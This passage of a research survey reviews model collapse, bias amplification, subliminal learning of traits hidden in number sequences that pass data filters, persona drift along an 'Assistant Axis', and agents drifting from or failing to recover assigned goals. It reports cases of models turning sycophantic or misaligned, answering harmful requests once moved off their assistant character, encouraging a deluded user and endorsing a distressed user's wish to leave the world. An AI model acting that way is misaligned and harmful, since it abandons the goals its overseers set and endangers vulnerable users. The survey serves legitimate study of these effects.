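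The survey's author suggests that long self-conversations move models away from their assistant character and back toward base-model behaviour. One result from Lopez-Sola and colleagues fits this idea. On a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive, a base version of Llama 3.1 gave answers close to people's, while the post-trained version was gloomier on three of the four scales. Self-conversation moved other models' answers back toward people's. However, the researchers didn't run conversations with the base model, and the open-ended prompt alone produced part of the shift. The OLMo results are evidence against the idea, because the meditative style became most common late in training.

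Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same conversations at every stage of one model's training, starting with the base model. With 100 conversations per stage, the margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points. A base model has no built-in chat format, so the model would need the same plain transcript with labelled speakers at every stage. If the base model's conversations narrowed as quickly as those from later stages but had no common theme, copying would be the likely cause of the narrowing, and post-training would be the likely source of the later theme. If the base model's conversations already turned to consciousness and spirituality, that theme would probably come from pretraining or the prompt.

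Researchers could then post-train two copies of the same base model to have different characters, such as a curious philosopher and a brisk engineer, and keep everything else the same. If Alexander is right, only the philosopher should drift toward spirituality. Having each model produce both monologues and conversations would show how much the format matters. Switching off induction heads partway through would test the role of copying, as long as the researchers check that the text still makes sense.

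## Training models on the output of earlier models

When each model trains on the previous one's output, the text tends to lose variety over the generations, an effect called model collapse. The loss is much smaller if developers keep the original data. This process can also change a particular trait, such as a habit of giving long answers. In most experiments, traits that researchers had added to a model faded or stayed about the same, and they grew mainly when some step in the process kept selecting for them.

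### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its average perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34, meaning that it predicted them much better. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these continuations, which made up a dataset the same size as the original. They ran the whole experiment five times.

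When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original text in the training data, later models predicted real articles less well. They report the loss ambiguously, as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe the perplexity curves in an earlier version of the study as rising, falling back and levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. The loss was minor when Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, but they also trained for twice as long in that condition, which may account for part of the difference.

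In one example, the prompt was about the architecture of English church towers. The first model continued with a muddled passage about revival architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The researchers also used the first model to score the text of later ones. Over the generations, more and more of the text was highly predictable to the first model, but the later models also produced some text that the first model would almost never have written. So the output narrowed and picked up new errors.

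The researchers' use of beam search probably added to the narrowing. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling, so a rare phrase can disappear from the next dataset even if the model has learned exactly how often it occurs. Repetition was also common, but it doesn't explain the whole effect, since perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repeated phrases.

### Three sources of error

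Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to sampling error. A finite dataset never matches the frequencies in its source exactly, and the next model learns the dataset's inaccurate frequencies.

Models can also lack the flexibility to represent the data, which is called expressivity error. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks is highest in the gap between them, where there is little data. Without the other errors, expressivity error would do damage only once, because a second bell curve fitted to the first one's output could match it perfectly.

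The remaining source of error is optimisation. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. Unlike sampling error, this error can push models in the same direction in every generation.

### Why rare cases vanish first

Sampling error alone can eliminate rare cases. Suppose that each model learns word frequencies perfectly and then produces 1,000 words at random to train the next one. A word with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing. For a word with a frequency of 1 in 100, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. If a word is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return.

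*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare cases often concern marginalised groups, so losing them can make a model less fair even if its average performance hardly changes.

If this process runs for long enough, only one word remains. Each word's chance of being the last one equals its share of the original text. As with the naive guesser in Cui and Yu's coin experiment, the variety disappears even though the process has no built-in bias toward any outcome.

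### The mathematics of a shrinking bell curve

A similar loss occurs with continuous quantities, such as height. Suppose each generation is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We draw *n* samples from the curve, fit a new curve to them, and repeat.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, uses the samples' own mean and their average squared distance from it. But the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate of the variance is too low on average:

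expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance

With *n* samples per generation, the expected variance after *t* generations is (1 − 1/*n*)*ᵗ* times the original. After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37% of the original with 100 samples per generation, and about 99% with 10,000.

Most chains end up with less variance than this average, because a few chains with unusually high variance pull it up. With 100 samples per generation, the median chain keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for defining collapse by what is likely to happen in a single chain. Developers of large models can't afford to train hundreds of chains, so an average over many chains is of little use to them.

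Shumailov and colleagues used a corrected formula that keeps the expected variance constant, and proved that the variance still shrinks to zero in practically every chain. Both can be true, as in the simpler case of a number that is equally likely to grow or shrink by half at each step. Its expected value never changes, but one step of each kind turns 1 into 0.75, so nearly every such number approaches zero in the long run.

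The mean also moves at random in each generation. With maximum likelihood, these movements shrink along with the variance, and the expected squared distance from the original mean approaches the original variance. A chain therefore ends up about as far from the original mean as a single random draw from the original curve, and separate chains end up in different places. With the corrected formula, the expected squared distance grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this movement of the mean, not the loss of variance, makes the error in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem become infinite.

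### Adding new data to the old

In these examples, each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding the new output to all the earlier data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models' error on the original stories kept rising when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

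Adding data also makes the training set larger, but size doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the old stories with new ones and made the training set as large as it would have been with both, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so neither condition included human writing. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not humans wrote it.

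Adding data worked less well for pictures of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with a linear model, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Let *c* be the error of the first model. With *d* inputs, *m* examples per generation and random noise of variance σ², *c* is σ²*d*/(*m* − *d* − 1). After *t* generations, the error is

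with replacement: *c* × *t*

with accumulation: *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

The sum in the second formula stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms it has. If *c* is 0.1, the error after 100 generations is 10 with replacement and 0.16 with accumulation.

The squares arise because the data from generation *t* make up only 1/*t* of the training set, so their noise has 1/*t* of the influence, and the error depends on the square of that influence. If the researchers discard the old data but make each new set larger in proportion to *t*, the terms become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The error after 100 generations is about 0.52 and keeps growing, though very slowly.

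Even when data accumulates, the error can end up 64% above the first model's. A limit on average error also doesn't guarantee that a model handles rare cases well. The rare cases in the original text remain in the training set, but by the hundredth generation that text is only 1% of the set.

### What counts as collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a model can collapse even if only 1% of its training data is synthetic, meaning generated by another model. Collapse here means that adding more data with the same mix of real and synthetic text eventually stops improving the model.

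Suppose we want to estimate a quantity whose true average is 100, but the synthetic examples average 110. If 1% of the examples are synthetic, the estimate approaches 100.1 as the dataset grows, and no amount of extra data will bring it to 100. In Dohmatob and colleagues' linear model with plentiful data, the error that remains is about

*p*² × mismatch

where *p* is the synthetic share and the mismatch is the squared difference between what the two kinds of data teach. In the example, the mismatch is 10², or 100, and the remaining squared error is 0.01. With *p* at 50%, it would be 25. A share of 1% does set a limit on improvement, but the limit is only a ten-thousandth of the mismatch, so it would matter little in many applications.

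In this theory, poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more than smaller ones. But models can become more robust past a certain size relative to the dataset.

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three are based on a model's average error, which must rise sharply in one, rise at all in another and grow without limit in the third. In four others, variety vanishes, rare cases are lost, distinct categories blur together or invented material appears. The last, from Dohmatob and colleagues, is based on how much additional data helps.

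These differences have led researchers to disagree about the same graph. In one study of an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The study described the increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the worst predictions depend on unrealistic practices, such as discarding old data after training a model. In practice, developers keep old data, collect more and filter it better over time. Under those conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they do expect some rare cases to disappear. Two of the review's authors also worked on the accumulation study, so they are not neutral in the dispute. But the review's point about definitions holds whichever side is right.

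In the word-frequency model, the expected number of generations until only one item remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of its variety. By this estimate, people could train trillions of models on web-scale data before noticing total collapse. But a fact that occurs only once or twice in the data can vanish in the first generation.

### Filtering and checking in 2026

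The dispute continued in 2026. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and warns that even a small synthetic share can cause it. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), adding a small, fixed share of human data is not enough to stop collapse, and researchers have not established how much is needed. Shumailov and colleagues found only a minor loss when they kept 10% of the original data, but their experiment covered only a few generations, so their result is consistent with this claim.

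*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another, in which a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing as long as all its data come from stable sources. For example, a small model could learn only from a larger one that continues to learn from people. On this account, whether errors can circulate matters more than the amount of synthetic text.

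Developers could try to filter out synthetic text, but they first have to recognise it. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies describe how collapse happens but don't give developers a way to check an unlabelled collection of text for it. Developers could instead keep any text that is good enough, whether a person or a model wrote it.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tested filtering model output before training on it, using two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages, and the next model was trained on all of them, a random 70%, or the best 70%. A larger model picked the best passages by checking whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether their statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved their meaning.

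The researchers measured how closely similarity in meaning matched similarity in sentence structure. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The early rise might have come from removing irregularities in the starting text, so they repeated the test with artificially regular text. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33, which makes that explanation less likely. Only the quality filter prevented the later decline.

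A random filter discards just as much text, so the benefit must have come from the choice of passages. However, even a perfect filter can only select from what a model has written, so it can't restore a rare fact that no passage mentions. A filter applied in every generation can also push the text toward whatever it selects for, so although it protects against collapse, it may also cause convergence.

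### Losing variety and gaining a trait

Suppose 100 chains of models all start with equal numbers of cheerful and gloomy stories. After many generations, 50 of the chains might produce only cheerful stories and the other 50 only gloomy ones. Every chain would have lost variety, but the loop would not favor either tone overall. If instead all 100 chains produced 90% cheerful stories on a wide range of subjects, the loop would have converged on a trait while keeping much of its variety.

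A single chain that becomes cheerful could fit either result, so researchers need to compare separate runs. Only the second result suggests an attractor as the term is used in the first section.

There is also some experimental evidence that the two processes are separate. *Can AI Retrain Itself Into a Bias Loop?* describes experiments on GPT-2 in which different sets of neurons drove bias growth and collapse. Accumulating data reduced both. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) looks at social biases, such as the association of certain jobs with certain groups, in models that train repeatedly on synthetic biographies. Its comparison group trains repeatedly on human-written biographies, which is a useful control because additional training on the same material might also increase a bias.

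### Choosing which outputs to pass on

Selection can determine which bias grows. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) start from the theory of iterated learning and assume that each model adopts the hypothesis to which it assigns the highest probability. As explained earlier, this can turn a slight bias into a strong one. If a filter rules out some hypotheses, the chain should end at one that the models favour among those that remain.

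The researchers first tested this with a puzzle about which objects turn on a light. A model worked out a rule from a few examples and used it to produce examples for the next model. They named one of the objects "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over the generations, the models grew more confident that the screen did not turn on the light. When the evidence against this was weak, they became nearly certain with five of the six versions of the prompt.

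Errors also built up unless something checked the rules. In the last generation, rules from an older version of GPT-3.5 explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples without checks, 7.0 when the model checked its own rules along the way, and 7.7 when an external program checked them. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 6.4, 7.0 and 7.5. The external check worked best, but it still allowed the bias about the screen, which didn't conflict with the examples.

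In another test, models invented acronyms, and each new batch served as examples for the next. When half of the starting acronyms were common English words, 96% of the final ones were common words. When the researchers used only the uncommon acronyms from each batch as examples, the final share of common words was 50%. The filter offset the models' preference for common words but didn't reverse it.

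Both of these tests kept the weights fixed, but Ren and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed them. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. In each round, Llama-2-7B wrote several answers to each prompt, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and Llama was trained on the best and worst. Its answers became longer from round to round. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, the answers lengthened more slowly and remained helpful, but a stronger demand for brevity made them less helpful.

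This shows that a small change in how outputs are selected can alter where repeated training leads. It is less clear whether the growth in length came from a bias in Llama itself. The judge may have been slightly biased toward longer answers, in which case selection in every round would have lengthened them without any such bias in Llama.

### Seven traits over repeated training

Roe and colleagues, who found that such traits mostly fade or persist, tested the widest range of them. They studied sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and the mystical manner they call bliss. They gave a model one of these traits by training it on a small set of examples. The model then answered questions about everyday problems, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the strength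 of the trait in each generation from 1 to 100.

A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait. When the models learned from free-form documents instead of answers, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs. Some of the 12 may be due to chance, because a high score in any one of the later cycles was enough.

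The few cases of growth were also fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in one model that started with 24 examples, but with 26 it dropped almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Where this trait grew strongest, the answers had turned into strings of lucky emoji. With more data per cycle, traits lasted longer, and in some runs bliss stayed at about the same level for 20 cycles.

The level scores over 20 cycles may still fit Ren and colleagues' theory that repeated learning amplifies biases. Each cycle started again from the original model, which didn't have the added trait. If the chain moves toward the original model's biases, the added trait should fade. It should fade more slowly when each generation passes on more data, just as a more accurate signal slows convergence in the theory of iterated learning. The level scores could therefore reflect a very slow decline.

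With DPO, by contrast, superstitious optimism and bliss regularly grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's weights. This growth mostly disappeared if training restarted from the original model each round.

The design made growth likely because the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so each round rewarded the model for moving further from where it started. This setup would be realistic if users consistently preferred the newest model's answers, for example because they were warmer. The experiment doesn't show that a trait would grow without such a preference.

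The DPO runs are also good evidence that a trait can grow without the text becoming less varied. As superstitious optimism increased, the models' word choices at first became less predictable. Variety fell only in the runs where the text became much less coherent.

None of these scores measures values in the first section's sense, because the models didn't have to give anything up. The misalignment answers come closest to doing so. In one, the model advised a user to put an entire work bonus into a single technology startup.

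### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Filtering training data may not stop a trait from spreading between models, because the trait can pass through data unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers in the right format, and train a student model on the rest. They never give the student the instruction about cats, but when they ask for its favourite animal, it may choose the cat far more often than before training.

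According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. A likely reason is that the change that makes a model favour cats also slightly alters which numbers it picks. When a student with the same weights learns to pick those numbers, the easiest adjustment may be a similar change, which also makes it favour cats. In a different model, numbers and cats would be connected differently. Transfer between different models is still possible if the teacher answers a broad range of questions instead of only continuing number sequences.

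Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex the change can be. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

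The system prompt also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B normally mentions wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with its usual system prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) contradicts the claim that the effect depends on LoRA. The researchers gave the teacher its bias by directly altering its internal activity, and the bias passed on more reliably, including without LoRA. Both results may be right, because a stronger or more consistent bias could survive a form of training that eliminates a weaker one. If so, "artifact" is too strong a word for subliminal learning in general, though it may fit the original version with a prompted teacher and an open model.

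*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) suggests that the hidden signal is spread widely through a model. The researchers trained students to match the internal state of a biased Qwen teacher at randomly chosen positions. Students that matched 500 or more positions were biased nearly as much as the teacher, and the bias largely disappeared only when they matched a single position. Matching internal states gives a student much more direct access to the teacher than training on lists of numbers does, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the signal gets through in text.

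### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, extended subliminal learning from one generation to ten. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples until it always named the owl when asked to choose an animal. This teacher continued 30,000 number sequences, and software kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on these answers, and that copy then produced the numbers used to train the next one. They built three such chains, using LoRA for all training.

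The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The first students did so in 55.6% of their answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. After the large initial drop, the rate fell by an average of about 10% of its value per generation. If that continued, it would reach about 1% by generation 38. As in Roe and colleagues' experiments, an added trait faded when every generation started from a model without it, but slowly enough to affect many generations.

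These rates may not be typical. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their answers passed the filter. The filter removed about 98% of the answers from two of the eight teachers they examined. In a chain that started from a teacher like those two, the preference did not pass on because the students had too little to learn from.

The prompt again made a large difference. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction the researchers had found in the owl-loving teachers. To test whether such a shift could affect behaviour, Vo and colleagues took the change in a tenth-generation student's activity under its usual prompt and added it to the original model, which then mentioned owls even with an empty prompt.

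This shows that the direction carries the preference, but not that the student would express it again in ordinary use without its usual prompt, because the researchers measured the change with that prompt in place. Still, testing the students only with an empty prompt would have led to the wrong conclusion that the preference had died out. A test of more serious traits over many generations would need to use several prompts and check the models' internal activity.

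## Character and goals over long working sessions

A working session with a language model can now run for hours. The context fills with the model's own messages and the results of its actions, so an early change in its manner or aim can influence later steps. Persona drift is movement away from a model's trained or assigned character, and goal drift is movement away from the objective someone gave an agent. In the longest sessions researchers have measured, persona drift appeared early and then levelled off. Newer models keep to their goals well under outside pressure, but many carry on with the wrong goal if they take over from a model that had drifted.

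### Instructions that fade

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, ran an early test of whether LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 keep following a system prompt during a conversation. They had two copies of a model talk for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". To test a copy in a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question and scored the reply with a short program. For the French prompt, the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

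Across 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the scores fell gradually, and each copy also began to follow its partner's instructions. The conversations lasted eight rounds, which was too short to show where the decline would end.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was attending less to its prompt. In a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, they tracked the share of one attention head's weight that went to the system prompt. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a message, then dropped sharply between its turns. Attention and instruction-following declined together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other, but a method that boosted attention to the prompt kept the instructions effective for longer.

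### Finding the assistant character inside a model

A system prompt assigns a character for one session, whereas post-training gives a model its default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default character in models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

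The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and asked each model the same 240 questions under every prompt. A judge model removed answers in which the tested model didn't play the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers for each role, then subtracted the average of the roles from the average activation over answers the model gave as itself. They call the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. An answer's position along this axis measures how much the model is working in its default character.

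The researchers also calculated the direction in which the roles differed most from one another, and it was similar to the first. Reviewers and consultants lay near one end, and bards and ghosts near the other.

Lu and colleagues also moved models along the axis by changing the models' activations directly. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger and pushed slightly away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When pushed strongly, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose. This fits the suggestion that long conversations between copies of a model turn spiritual because they carry the model away from the assistant character, but Lu and colleagues did not test such conversations.

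The axis seems to partly predate post-training. When the researchers pushed base models toward the assistant end, the models more often described their job as that of a therapist or consultant and less often gave it a religious purpose.

### Which conversations move a model

To study ordinary use, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. All three models being tested stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. They moved furthest when the simulated users asked them to reflect on their own processes, demanded descriptions of inner experience, requested a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress.

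In a statistical model, the user's latest message alone predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message. Much of the drift may therefore come from changes in what the user writes. If a conversation about loneliness grows more desperate, the language model's position will shift with it, even if no change accumulates in the model itself.

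On this account, the drift should reverse when the subject changes, and in one example it did. A user told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, which moved it far from the assistant end. After several how-to requests, it returned to its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This resembles the return to an attractor after a disturbance, but the evidence is a single conversation.

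Moving away from the assistant character also carries some risk. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The further the role had moved the model from the assistant character, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of role also mattered, as Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel even though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant.

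### Limiting the movement

The researchers then set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the model's activation, *v* the axis (scaled to length 1), *h*·*v* the position along it, and *τ* the minimum, the rule is

new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Suppose the minimum is 5. If the activation's position is 3, the last term is −2, so the rule moves the activation 2 units toward the assistant end. If its position is 7, the term is 0 and the activation stays the same. The researchers applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

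Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. But the researchers measured this on prompts that order a model to play a harmful character, not on gradual drift. They also used these prompts to choose the best of many settings, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

The researchers offer only case studies for gradual drift. In one, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they had uncovered an AI's hidden mind and whose family was worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. Real users might have replied differently to these calmer answers.

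### Thousands of steps of coding

Fifteen turns is short for a working session. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, most of them from software work with Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The one they studied most closely had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. To avoid affecting the session, they copied its context at 12 points and asked each copy some unrelated questions, such as which programming language was its favourite. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant manner. A model scored high if it said it had no preferences and low if it chose Python. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

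Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In a later test of newer models, the drop was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and nearly zero for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. All the models in the main comparison read the same record of a Claude Code session, so the results show how they respond to someone else's work, not how they change while doing their own.

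The researchers repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. The shift had appeared by a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly. It also persisted through compaction, in which software replaces old context with a summary. The average change across 169 compactions was only −0.03. Passages from an unrelated session, or from the same session in scrambled order, had a similar effect to the real context. The shift therefore looks more like an immediate response to technical material than a habit that builds up over hours.

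The size of the shift is uncertain. Sonnet 5's average shift was 0.165 points according to the main judge, but five judges disagreed even about its direction. They agreed more on which models changed most. Simple counts of features such as hedging also showed the change in the session that all 23 models read. Answers to direct questions about identity barely changed, so the shift was mainly in how the models answered and which preferences they stated.

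A short reminder returned nearly all the models to their usual manner. However, it described them as AI assistants without aesthetic preferences, which almost gives away the right answer to a question about favourites. In a separate test of output formats, an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked just as well. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists other remedies, including reinforcement learning that rewards a consistent character, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55% in one study. According to the paper, researchers don't yet know whether reminders work better when software sends them in response to drift or on a fixed schedule.

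### Noise and a restoring pull

A change that levels off could mean that something pulls the model back. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, built a model of drift on this idea. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a test model gave to possible next tokens with those that GPT-4.1 gave for the same conversation. Their measure, *D*, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they diverge. It changes from turn *t* to the next turn according to

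*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

where *g* is the systematic change, *η* is random noise and *δ* is the effect of a reminder of the goal. There is a restoring pull if *g* is negative when *D* is high and positive when it is low.

To estimate this pull, they fitted a straight line to the changes:

average change in *D* = *a* + *b* × *D*

The change is zero when *D* is −*a*/*b*, which they take as the level where drift settles. As with the line for transmission chains, each step multiplies the distance from this level by a fixed number, here 1 + *b*.

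In one task, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B rewrote a passage for eight turns. They had to write three bullet points in an academic tone while further instructions asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other task, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. *D* did not keep growing in either task. The fitted level in the rewriting task was 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 14.8 for Llama-3.1-70B.

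Reminders at turns 4 and 7 of the customer task reduced the average *D* by 6–12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the smaller Llama model's fitted level to 17.6 but raised the larger one's to 15.7.

The evidence for a restoring pull is weaker than the evidence that reminders help. If *D* were an independent random number around 15 at every turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the line would have a slope *b* of about −1 and a level of 15. The fitted slope for Llama-3.1-70B is −1.05, almost exactly what such noise would produce.

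For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope is −2.44, so each turn multiplies the distance from the fitted level by −1.44. *D* would therefore overshoot by more every turn and never settle at 17.6. Each eight-turn run also gives only seven changes in *D*. The experiment shows that *D* stayed within bounds for eight to ten turns, but it doesn't show that anything pulled *D* back.

### An agent with two competing goals

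Goal drift is easier to interpret when an agent has to spend money. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini manage a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock served both goals. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that served the assigned goal, compared with an undisturbed run. An agent that spent 80% on them in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test scored 0.2.

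In one experiment, the agent received news articles and emails promoting the other goal for 30 steps, each representing a quarter of a year. With a simple prompt, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Calling the goal the agent's "one and only goal" in the prompt nearly eliminated the drift.

Agents had more difficulty returning to a goal after working on another. Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit first and then switch to low emissions. The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more they drifted in the ten steps after the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones. Agents generally drifted more by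 keeping old stocks than by buying new ones.

Agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the interim phase with one token repeated thousands of times, so context length was not the main cause of the drift. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's earlier replies and actions with random strings, drift rose with the number of replaced replies. Agents therefore seem to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, much as models copy phrases in a conversation, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

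### Drift inherited from another model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first of these experiments with the newer models GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Apart from small fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did.

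The researchers then had the newer models take over for ten steps after GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini model mostly drifted further. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it fully. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to it. In the hardest version, after a 32-step interim phase, only GPT-5.1 returned to the goal every time. The others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

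Having an agent take over from another model tests stability directly, because the agent starts away from its goal and must return to it. GPT-5.1 did return, so the assigned goal acts like an attractor for it. Qwen3 kept to the same goal from a clean start but did not return to it after taking over, so a model that never drifts on its own may still be unable to recover.

The result also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift there, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than rebalancing a portfolio. Many people would prefer an agent that drifted in this task, so a low drift score shows obedience but not necessarily good values.

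### When instructions conflict with a model's values

The direction of goal drift can reveal which values a model favours. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming requests. Each agent had a standing rule to put one value ahead of another, for example by sending out user records without anonymising them. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the rule. Software checked each piece of code for violations, and the researchers ran each condition ten times.

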